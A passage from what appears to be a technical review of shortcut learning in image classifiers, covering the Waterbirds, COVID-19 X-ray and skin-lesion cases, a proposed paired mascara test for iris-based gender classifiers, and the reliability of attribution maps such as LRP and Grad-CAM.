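When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large weights, the network could no longer memorize every training image, and worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0 to 21.3 percent. Average accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. When they combined the penalty with training that focused on whichever group currently had the highest error, worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6 percent, with an average of 96.6 percent. This method requires a label for the confound on every training image, which for an iris dataset means recording who wears makeup.

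Hermann and colleagues used pictures from the same benchmark to test availability. Networks classified birds on conflicting backgrounds more accurately when the researchers made the background harder to use by enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background or taking away its color.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned what waterbirds look like. The early layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of them to produce the answer. If the features describe both the bird and the background, the network can fail because the last layer gives too much weight to the background.

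Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50 in the ordinary way on Waterbirds, then tested it on birds against plain gray backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8 percent with the usual backgrounds and 93.7 percent with gray ones. Even a network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds improved from 38.4 to 94 percent.

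They then kept the earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training (percent) | New last layer (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| Waterbirds | Average | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | Worst group | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| CelebA | Average | 95.3 | 91.3 |

Since the features had not changed, they must already have contained most of the information needed to classify the worst group. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on both datasets because the new last layer gave less weight to a cue that is usually right.

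However, the networks had already trained on ImageNet, which includes many pictures of birds, so they may have learned the bird features there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit matched the label in 95 or 99 percent of the training images, a new last layer could use the other half of the image almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. When the digit always matched, this still worked if the other half showed a second digit or a piece of clothing, but less well if it showed a car or truck. The networks that Shah and colleagues studied may therefore have retained some information about the vehicles without using it.

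A new last layer can't recover information that earlier layers have discarded. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that networks trained from scratch tend to lose the intended feature in their later layers, though less so in vision transformers, a newer design that divides a picture into patches. So the method may not work for a network trained only on eye photographs, even though it worked on Waterbirds.

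Kuehlkamp and Bowyer ran a similar test with a linear classifier on fixed VGG features. The classifier's results when trained on images without makeup suggest that the features captured other differences around the eye, but little useful information from the iris. However, VGG had learned those features from everyday photographs, so they might not describe iris texture well.

### Larger pretrained models

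Recent models are much larger than the networks in these experiments and have trained on far more images. They still use shortcuts, although some use them much less.

Worst-group accuracy rises steadily with model size in DINOv2, a family of models trained on unlabeled images. *A²* (2026) reports 72.7 percent on Waterbirds for the smallest model, which has 21 million weights, and 92.8 percent for the largest, which has 1.1 billion. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy narrows from 16 points to 5.

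*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) trained six pretrained networks on a harder version of Waterbirds with two confounds. Accuracy in the group where both confounds pointed to the wrong answer rose from 54.7 to 85.4 percent with larger networks and more extensive pretraining, but none of the networks stopped using the shortcuts. The paper's proposed method for removing shortcuts reached at least 97.1 percent at every size, so the task itself wasn't the obstacle.

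The gap can be much wider when a classifier uses a large model's features without changing them. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) trained a linear classifier on features from CLIP, a model that learned from captioned pictures. The task, UrbanCars, was to tell city cars from country cars, with the background and a nearby object as confounds. The classifier scored 81.2 percent overall but 38.7 percent in the worst group where both confounds were misleading.

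In the broadest comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) found that model size made no reliable difference. They tested 194 models that, like CLIP, had learned from pictures and text. Without training on the tasks, the models classified each picture by matching it to short descriptions. The table shows how closely the ranking of models by size or training data matched their ranking by accuracy, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

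| Test | Number of weights | Amount of training data |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, overall accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| CelebA, worst group (one confound) | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars, worst group (two confounds) | 0.05 | 0.41 |

Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. On UrbanCars, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average, but it did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. In one series of three models, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4 to 34.4 to 50.4 percent as size increased. Because the results vary so much, the average is poor evidence that size does harm. ImageNet accuracy is also a bad guide to which models will rely on a shortcut. Among models scoring 83 to 85 percent on ImageNet, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars ranged from about 31 to 86 percent.

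The wording of the descriptions may explain some of the swings. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, a large CLIP model with no training on the task had a worst-group accuracy of 83.5 percent when the descriptions named species and 34.5 percent when they mentioned habitats. When Sarridis and colleagues used a broader set of descriptions, the correlation with size on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still weak.

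Models that answer questions about pictures make similar mistakes. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 124 questions about pictures with a misleading cue, such as ski poles carried by a person who is walking. All 15 models tested scored below the 40.7 percent expected from guessing, although they got 64 to 85 percent of ordinary questions right. The questions came from GPT-4o's mistakes, so its own score of 15 percent is unsurprising. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which played no part in selecting them, scored 27 percent on these questions and 79 percent on ordinary ones. Newer models may do better.

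Yang and colleagues also trained one of the smaller models on artificial pictures with misleading cues. Its accuracy on questions with other misleading cues, absent from that training, rose from 35.2 to 78.4 percent. Its performance on ordinary questions fell, as average accuracy had on Waterbirds, because the cues it had learned to rely on less usually point to the correct answer.

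## Tests that remove, add or reverse the suspected cue

Once researchers suspect a shortcut, they can change the pictures and see whether the classifier's answers change. They can hide the intended signal, make the cue conflict with the label, or add or remove the cue while keeping the subject the same. These edits can also alter a picture in unintended ways, so each test needs controls.

### Hiding the intended signal

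If a classifier still works on pictures that no longer show what it is supposed to measure, something else in them must predict the label.

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tried this on chest X-rays early in the pandemic. Most published classifiers had learned from COVID-19 X-rays from one online repository and other X-rays from different collections, so a network could score well by recognizing the collection. Maguolo and Nanni scaled each X-ray so that its shorter side measured 360 pixels and blacked out a 300-pixel square in the middle, which hid most of the lungs. They then trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to identify which of four collections each X-ray came from.

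They measured performance by the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random picture from the class it is meant to detect than to a random picture from the other class. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With the lungs hidden, the AUCs for telling the COVID-19 repository from each of the other three collections were 0.928, 0.987 and 0.993.

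The black square itself may have helped the network. The X-rays had different proportions, and resizing them to the square format the network needed turned the black square in a wide X-ray into a tall rectangle. Maguolo and Nanni therefore repeated the test after cropping the X-rays to similar proportions and evening out their contrast. The three AUCs were still between 0.921 and 0.974.

This shows that the combined data contained a very effective shortcut. Maguolo and Nanni trained their own networks on the blacked-out pictures, so their result doesn't show that any published COVID-19 classifier used the shortcut.

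They also trained networks to separate COVID-19 X-rays from the rest and tested them on a collection left out of training. With the lungs hidden, a fair test should give an AUC of about 0.5. They got 0.68, 0.62 and 0.36, depending on the collection left out. The 0.36 came from testing on children's X-rays, which looked so unlike the other non-COVID images that the network tended to rate them as more likely to show COVID-19 than the real cases. So an AUC well below 0.5 is also a sign that a network is responding to the source of the images.

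In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) studied networks that judge whether a skin lesion is melanoma, and removed the intended signal from the images in stages. They blacked out the lesion but kept its outline, then covered the outline with a fitted box, then enlarged the box to at least 250 by 250 pixels in a 299 by 299 image. They trained and tested a new network on each version. In a follow-up, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) also replaced the skin around each lesion with the same average background. The table gives the AUCs.

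| What covers the lesion | Real surroundings | Same background in every picture |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Black shape with the lesion's outline | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Fitted black box | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Large black box | 0.711 | 0.598 |

With the large box and real surroundings, only a rim of skin was visible, yet the network still scored 0.711. Bissoto and colleagues also trained a control network on all-black pictures, and its AUC was 0.50. They point out that 157 German dermatologists had averaged 0.67 on a benchmark of 100 skin images. The dermatologists judged different pictures, so this doesn't show that the network was better, but 0.711 is far too high for pictures without a lesion.

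Some of the remaining accuracy came from medically relevant information rather than shortcuts. Doctors consider a lesion's border and diameter when they diagnose melanoma, and the black outline shows both. The fitted box still shows the approximate size. Only the large box was meant to hide everything of medical interest.

### Setting the cue against the label

Researchers can also keep the intended signal and make the suspected cue point to the wrong answer. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this with ImageNet pictures from nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles. They cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another picture. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary pictures of the nine classes.

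| Test pictures | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Original | 96.3 |
| Object on a background from the same class | 89.9 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6 |
| Object on a background from one particular wrong class | 71.2 |

Xiao and colleagues measure reliance on the background by comparing the two middle rows, which gives a gap of 14.3 points. Comparing random backgrounds with the original pictures would give 20.7 points, but 6.4 of those are lost even when the new background suits the object. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which can cause errors even in a network that doesn't use what the background shows.

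The gap was 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes, and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading backgrounds, and for 87.5 percent of the objects they found at least one that made a network choose the background's class. That figure is a worst case, so it is a poor guide to how often backgrounds mislead a network in ordinary use.

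Same-class backgrounds are a good but imperfect control. A pasted fish will usually match the lighting and color of another underwater scene better than those of a road, so some of the gap may come from mismatched lighting and color. Whether using the background counts as an error depends on the task. People also rely on the setting when an object is blurred.

Bissoto and colleagues built "trap sets" from pictures of skin lesions. They labeled seven kinds of artifacts, including rulers, hair, ink and gel bubbles, and divided the pictures so that the correlations between artifacts and malignancy in training were reversed in testing. On the trap test, one type of network had an AUC of 0.526 and another had 0.447, where guessing would give 0.5.

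A network can score near chance on a test like this and still have learned something about the intended signal. The networks that scored 0.526 on the trap test reached 0.785 on a separate collection in which nobody had reversed the artifacts. The artifacts outweighed the intended signal when the two disagreed. The trap sets are also designed to exaggerate the problem. In the original data, each artifact correlated only modestly with malignancy, so a network trained on that data might rely on the artifacts less.

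The equivalent test for the iris would use women without makeup and men wearing mascara. A classifier that relied only on makeup would get everyone wrong, while one that used only iris texture would do as well as usual. Worst-group accuracy on the Notre Dame datasets can cover the women without makeup, but none of the men wear makeup, so the full test would require new photographs of men who do.

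### What a mask can give away

Blacking out part of a picture adds a black shape that can itself help predict the label, as the occlusion mask did for gender in the 2017 iris experiments.

The skin-lesion results give an estimate of the size of this leak. When every picture has the same background and a black box hides the lesion, the pictures differ only in the size and position of the box. If the box revealed nothing, the AUC should be 0.5, but it was 0.670 for fitted boxes and 0.598 for large ones. With real surroundings, the large-box network scored 0.711, so the box alone could account for nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Bissoto and colleagues also found that networks trained with black boxes grouped lesions of similar size and position together much more than networks trained on whole pictures did.

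Blacking out an object along its outline can reveal more about it than covering it with a rectangle, because its shape stays visible. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which the object was blacked out. Accuracy was 70.9 percent when the black area followed the object's outline and 54.3 percent when it was a rectangle. This comparison overstates what the outline reveals, because the outline version also leaves more of the background visible. They avoided most of that problem with a network trained on objects with random backgrounds, which were of little use for learning to classify the objects. It scored 26.7 percent when the black area followed the outline and 15.3 percent when it was a rectangle, while guessing would give 11.1 percent.

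Filling a hole in an image with realistic content can be worse than leaving it black. Xiao and colleagues avoided using neural networks to fill holes because a network that had learned that insects sit on flowers might fill a gap in a flower with an insect. They filled some of the holes with repeated strips of the surrounding background.

One remedy is to use the same mask for every picture, as Kuehlkamp and Bowyer did. But a shared mask fits no individual exactly, so it hides some of the intended signal in some pictures and leaves some of the cue in others. *Mask of truth* (2024) instead enlarges the masks in steps, on chest X-rays and pictures of the back of the eye. This gradually blurs the masks' outline and also shows how far from the lungs or the optic disc the useful information lies.

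The other main problem is that a blacked-out picture looks like nothing in the training data. A classifier may fail on it because the black area is strange, even if it never used the hidden part. Training a new classifier on masked pictures removes the strangeness, but it also changes what the test measures:

| Result | Original classifier tested on masked pictures | New classifier trained and tested on masked pictures |
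|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays high | The classifier doesn't need the hidden part | The visible part, or the mask, predicts the label |
| Accuracy falls to chance | The classifier needs the hidden part, or the mask confuses it | The visible part contains little that this kind of classifier can learn |

The skin-lesion and X-ray results belong in the right-hand column. They show which cues were available, but not whether a classifier trained on whole pictures would use them. Running both versions of the test gives a fuller answer. If the original classifier fails on masked pictures but one trained on them succeeds, either the original was using the hidden part or the mask itself caused the errors.

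Hiding a control region of equal area helps separate those two explanations. Suppose that hiding the iris lowers a classifier's accuracy by 6 points, and hiding an equally large patch of skin lowers it by 4. Most of the 6-point loss would then come from having a large black patch anywhere in the picture. Kuehlkamp and Bowyer's comparison of equal areas served a similar purpose.

Researchers can also vary what they put in place of the part they remove. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of how backgrounds affect object recognition, places cut-out objects on plain black, plain white and random-noise backgrounds. If a result holds for all three, the choice of replacement probably didn't cause it.

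### Editing faces with generative models

A generative model can change one feature of a face without leaving a black patch in the picture. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues used this method in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) to find which features cause gender classifiers to misclassify faces.

Their generator, StyleGAN2, turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. They generated 5,000 faces, paid people to rate features such as hair length and skin tone, and fitted a linear model that predicted each rating from the numbers. Changing the numbers to raise the predicted hair length gives the face longer hair. It may also make the face look more feminine, because long hair and a feminine appearance tend to go together in the pictures the generator learned from.

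To reduce this, they removed the part of each direction that also changes another feature. If **n** is the direction for hair length and **m** is the direction for gender, both of length 1, the corrected direction is

**v** = **n** − (**n** · **m**) **m**

Since **v** · **m** = 0, a step along **v** changes the predicted hair length and leaves the predicted gender as it was.

Balakrishnan and colleagues used this method to make 1,000 sets of eight matched faces. Each set covered every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and a male or female appearance. After they removed unrealistic or ambiguous faces and those of children and teenagers, 5,335 pictures remained. They tested two ResNet-50 networks, trained on different collections of face photographs.

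An earlier study tested commercial gender classifiers on photographs of members of six parliaments and found that they made the most mistakes on dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested their own networks on a replica of that dataset. On the generated faces, however, skin tone had a negligible effect, while hair length, age, facial hair and makeup all mattered. Almost none of the light-skinned women in the parliamentary photographs had short hair, so the earlier comparison probably mixed the effect of hair length with that of skin tone.

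The result applies to those two networks and that task. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) used generated faces to test systems that identify people, and found the lowest error rates for faces that viewers perceived as White.

The edits sometimes changed features other than the intended one. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, which may be why longer hair did not make the networks misclassify men more often. Changing a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings. Balakrishnan and colleagues had people rate every finished picture and used a regression to estimate the effect of each feature with the others held constant. The regression can correct for the added beards but not the earrings, because people rated beards but did not rate earrings.

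Their finding about makeup is also weaker than their finding about hair. They varied hair length on purpose, but for makeup they only used ratings of differences that already existed between the faces. The effect they report for makeup is therefore an adjusted correlation, not the result of adding makeup to a face.

This method would be hard to apply to irises. A generated face has no true gender, so Balakrishnan and colleagues used the gender that viewers perceived. Nobody knows how to tell a man's iris from a woman's by looking, so a generated iris would have no label. Researchers would instead have to edit photographs of real people whose gender is on record.

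Diffusion models, which produce pictures by removing noise step by step, can edit real photographs. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) used one to change hair length in 160 celebrity photographs. The researchers painted rough strokes where hair should appear or disappear, and the model turned the strokes into realistic hair or background. The researchers then measured how often a classifier's prediction flipped. *DiffClean* (2025) uses a diffusion model to remove makeup from photographs of faces in order to improve age estimates. Running a gender classifier on the photographs before and after the removal would directly test for a makeup shortcut, if the diffusion model changed nothing else.

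Editing one cue in a photograph without changing anything else is difficult. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) tested six models that edit faces from written instructions, and all six changed more than they were instructed to. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), edits meant to make a woman look male removed her makeup but kept her long hair. The model had learned from celebrity photographs in which some men have long hair, so makeup was the stronger sign of gender. An older editing method forced the change by pasting facial hair onto women, which left visible flaws.

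*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used a StyleGAN-family generator to find changes that make a face classifier label faces "male". Those changes included less makeup and less lipstick. The classifier may well have been using makeup, but the generator was also trained on celebrity photographs and could have removed the makeup as a side effect of changing something else.

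Researchers can measure where an edit changes a picture. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) compared 480 pairs of edited pictures and found an average difference of 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. The edits therefore stayed mostly within the face, though this check can't show that only the intended feature changed there. It would be less useful for mascara, because lashes often hang over the iris, and a model that repaints a lash also has to generate the piece of iris behind it.

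### Photographing the same subject twice

Photographing the same subject with and without the cue avoids the problems of editing. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) did this in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* to test a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. They suspected that it was reacting to the violet ink surgeons use to mark skin. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink, and also cropped the ink out of the marked pictures.

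| Pictures | Moles correctly judged benign | Melanomas detected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 90 of 107 (84.1 percent) | 22 of 23 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 49 of 107 (45.8 percent) | 23 of 23 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 104 of 107 (97.2 percent) | 23 of 23 | 0.993 |

The ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. A test on melanomas alone would have missed the problem, because the classifier detected one more of them with ink than without. The AUC fell only slightly, because it depends on how the classifier ranks the lesions, and ink raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike. The extra false alarms appear when a fixed cutoff separates "benign" from "melanoma", as it must in a clinic.

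Cropping the pictures was a less precise test than comparing inked and clean skin. The classifier did better on cropped pictures than on pictures that had never contained ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It may have removed other distractions or made the lesion larger in the frame. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common on melanomas in the training pictures, which would explain the shortcut, but their experiment tested only the finished classifier.

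### A paired test for mascara

The same design would work for mascara. The GFI-C dataset includes 143 women with photographs both with and without makeup. As an invented example, suppose that a classifier labels 120 of them "woman" when they wear makeup and 95 when they don't:

| | "Woman" without makeup | "Man" without makeup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Woman" with makeup | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| "Man" with makeup | 5 | 18 | 23 |
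| Total | 95 | 48 | 143 |

The prediction is the same in both photographs for 108 women, who provide no evidence about the direction of any effect. McNemar's test uses only the other 35. If makeup made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, so about half of the 35 should go each way. Here 30 women are "woman" only with makeup and 5 are "woman" only without it. The test statistic is the square of the difference divided by the sum:

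(30 − 5)² / (30 + 5) = 625 / 35 ≈ 17.9

By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about once in 20 tests. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 5 would occur about once in 45,000. The effect is 25 women out of 143, or 17.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7.6 points.

The totals from the ink study put a lower limit on its statistic. Ink caused a net increase of 41 false alarms. Only 17 moles were wrong without ink, so at most 17 could have changed from wrong to right, and at most 58 from right to wrong. The statistic is therefore at least 41²/75, or about 22.4.

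For mascara, a result like the invented one would show that the classifier's answers depend on something that differs between the two photographs. Each woman is compared with herself, so differences in anatomy or ancestry between women who wear makeup and women who don't could not explain the result, although they could in the 2017 experiments.

That result would not show that makeup explains all of the classifier's accuracy. The 95 women labeled "woman" without makeup, 66 percent of the total, would not be evidence of a signal in the iris either. If the classifier also labeled 66 percent of men "woman", it could not tell women from men without makeup.

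A woman's photographs with and without makeup in GFI-C could be years apart and differ in focus, lighting or pupil size. The dataset also has two photographs of each eye for the men, which would show how often predictions change for reasons other than makeup. If the women's makeup photographs tended to be the later ones, researchers could put the men's photographs in date order and check whether predictions drift toward "woman" over time. New photographs taken minutes apart, before and after applying mascara, would be better. They could include men, and predictions for them should also shift toward "woman" if the classifier uses mascara.

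All 143 women would have to be left out of training, because an ordinary split would put only about a fifth of them, or 29 women, in the test set. With the same proportions as in the example, about six predictions would then change in one direction and one in the other, giving a statistic of about 3.6, which is too low to be significant. Each woman should also count only once, because her two eyes are not independent cases.

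No study appears to have run this test on iris photographs. Kuehlkamp and Bowyer used their pairs for training. The closest work on makeup concerns whole faces. In *Impact of Facial Cosmetics on Automatic Gender and Age Estimation*, Chen, Dantcheva and Ross studied how cosmetics affect software that estimates gender, including when men use makeup to look like women. A face also includes lips, skin and eyebrows, so even a large effect on face predictions would not show how much mascara changes a prediction made from an iris photograph.

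## Finding a shortcut that nobody has suspected

Removing or adding a cue is useful only after someone suspects it. Researchers had been predicting gender from the iris for ten years before anyone labeled the makeup in their photographs. Several methods can help researchers find a shortcut without naming a cue first, and some have exposed shortcuts that researchers had overlooked. But in the best-controlled test, people using these methods did not reliably reject a faulty classifier unless they had been warned about possible cues. For mascara, the most promising method may have been the simpler one of looking for what the misclassified photographs had in common.

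### From a score to a map

An attribution map marks the pixels that a method judges to have influenced a classifier's output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces one by dividing the network's score for a class among the pixels of the picture. It starts at the output and works back one layer at a time. Each unit passes its share of the score, called its relevance, to the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

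R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of unit j, z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j, and the sum over k covers every unit that feeds into j.

Suppose a tiny network gives an eye a score of 10 for "woman", with 8 coming from one hidden unit and 2 from another. A lash pixel supplies three quarters of the first unit's input and a lid pixel supplies the rest, so the lash pixel receives 6 and the lid pixel receives 2. The lid pixel and an iris pixel each supply half of the second unit's input, so each receives 1. The map then shows 6 for the lash, 3 for the lid and 1 for the iris, which add up to the original 10.

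A gradient map shows, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to find which regions support a class, then enlarges the result to the size of the picture. In ResNet-18, that layer has only 7 by 7 cells for a picture of the usual size. An iris that spans a third of the picture would be two or three cells wide, so Grad-CAM could not separate a lash from the iris behind it.

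### Sorting many maps into groups

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used LRP to compare a pretrained neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes small patches of the picture. Both recognized horses well in a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner of some pictures, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source.

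Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's answer but barely changed the network's. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

Nobody can inspect thousands of maps this way, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated the search. They shrank the maps to a common size and used spectral clustering, which links similar maps and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. The links form a matrix whose eigenvalues indicate how many groups there are. If there are four well-separated groups, for example, the first four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger. The researchers then looked at examples from each group.

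They found four groups for the horse photographs. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two both showed the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

The researchers already knew about the tag from individual maps, so finding it again is only modest evidence that grouping can reveal something unsuspected. The airplane shortcut is better evidence, because they had missed it when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye and noticed it only after grouping the maps. The neural network took square pictures, so the software had padded the edges, and around airplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding, and changing it strongly affected the network's output.

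Grouping might work well on normalized irises, because the upper lid is always in roughly the same place. But someone would still have to work out what each group means. Tapia and colleagues' 2016 plot of the most useful iris-code bits was something like an average attribution map. It highlighted the area near the lids and lashes but didn't show that makeup was the cause.

### Maps that hardly depend on the network

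A saliency map can look convincing and still reveal little about the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this in two ways. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and continuing until no learned weights were left. They recomputed the maps at each stage, because a map that explains what the network has learned should change as the learned weights are removed.

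Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed as the researchers randomized the network's layers. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced practically the same map throughout, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the picture gave mixed results. The signs of their values became unrelated to the original ones almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph with several layers randomized.

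The second test used networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95 percent of the training pictures. These networks could only guess on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape explained the network's answer.

Adebayo and colleagues compare saliency maps to the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using any neural network. Eyelashes have sharp edges, so a saliency method that behaves like an edge detector would highlight them in an iris photograph whether or not the classifier used them.

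Later papers criticized the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. It used pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. When a picture has only one object, a good map and an edge detector may highlight much the same pixels.

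Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the 2018 study compared maps. One of its measures was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and near 0 for unrelated ones. Part of the formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method produces random noise, the covariance is about zero and the similarity is very low. The test counts a low similarity as a success, so a useless method can get an excellent score.

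They also argue that a faithful map should partly survive when only the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't respond to it either, so the lake should stay blank on the map. In their own test, they covered the highlighted regions with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the network's output. LRP and guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient methods.

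Five of the six people who wrote this reply also worked on the horse-tag paper, so they were defending a method they use. Their objections are still good reasons not to rank methods by the randomization test. But surviving lower layers can't explain why guided backpropagation barely changed when every layer was random.

### Why a map can miss mascara

Attribution maps show which pixels affect a classifier's output, but testing for a mascara shortcut requires knowing what those pixels depict. If a map highlights unmasked pixels in a normalized iris image, the classifier will seem to be using the iris, even if those pixels depict lashes.

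Brightness is even harder to recognize. Suppose a classifier uses only the average brightness of N pixels and gives darker pictures a higher score for "woman":

f(x) = −(1/N) · Σ x_p

The gradient is −1/N at every pixel, so a gradient map is flat. Multiplying it by the picture gives −x_p/N, which is a negative of the photograph. LRP in its basic form gives the same result here. The resulting map would show every furrow and pit in the iris, and a researcher could easily take it as evidence that the classifier uses texture, even though this classifier uses none.

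Multiplying by the picture can also hide a classifier's reliance on the occlusion mask. If the software stores black as zero, masked pixels get a value of zero, so the map would leave the mask blank even if the classifier relied entirely on its shape.

A classifier can also use the absence of a cue. If it labels a woman "man" because she isn't wearing mascara, no pixel in her photograph shows the reason. LRP still divides the score among the pixels, so it will highlight something else.

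### Maps of similarity and fine detail

Newer methods are designed to show more than which parts of a picture a model relies on. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) applies two extensions of LRP to models trained without labels for the task. The first, BiLRP, explains why a model treats two pictures as similar. A model like CLIP turns each picture into a list of features, and the similarity of two pictures is the sum of the products of matching features. BiLRP traces each product back to pairs of regions, one in each picture.

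They tested PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, by training a classifier on its features to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The classifier's accuracy was 88.6 percent, averaged over the two classes. It wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 negative X-rays (40 percent) from the repository that supplied the COVID-19 cases, but none of those from one large hospital collection. With only 25 X-rays, the true rate for the repository could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower.

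BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP matched pairs of COVID-19 X-rays largely by the writing on them. According to BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an account from the researchers' institute in Berlin, PubMedCLIP inherited this from CLIP. In CLIP itself, Kauffmann and colleagues found that a logo in the corner made photographs of garbage trucks look alike. They then added the logo to every picture in a test on eight kinds of truck:

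| Features used by the truck classifier | Original pictures (percent correct) | Logo on every picture (percent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| CLIP without the features most responsive to text | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 |

This shows that the cue found with the map affects accuracy, and that removing a few features fixed the problem. It is weaker evidence that the map can reveal unsuspected shortcuts, because earlier work had already connected logos with the garbage truck class.

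The second extension separates relevance by how fine the detail is. The researchers inserted a step that turns a picture into a sum of wave patterns and then back into the same picture. This doesn't change the prediction, but it lets LRP assign relevance to coarse and fine patterns separately. The researchers applied this to software that finds manufacturing defects by comparing a product's photograph with photographs of flawless ones. Most of the relevance was on the defects, but some was on very fine detail in the background.

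That suggested the software would fail if the fine detail changed. The journal article *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025) reports that switching to a smoother way of shrinking the photographs raised the share of missed defects from 4 to 26 percent, although picture quality improved. Blurring every photograph slightly at the start prevented most of the loss in performance. This is a better example of an unsuspected cue, because nobody inspecting the photographs would have noticed it.

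The same analysis could show how much of a gender prediction comes from fine iris texture and how much from broad dark areas. It would not be enough on its own to tell whether the classifier relies on the iris or on mascara, because eyelashes also have fine edges.

### When the user doesn't know the cue

Most successes involve researchers who know the method well and sometimes know what they are looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case, in which the shortcut is unknown. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In one class of each dataset they planted a cue, which was a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

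The researchers checked that each network used its cue by adding the cue to pictures from other classes. A network counted as faulty if more than 85 percent of its predictions switched to the class with the cue, and as normal if fewer than 10 percent did. They then computed maps for pictures with the tag and used SSIM to compare them with an ideal map showing only the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty network | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, normal network |
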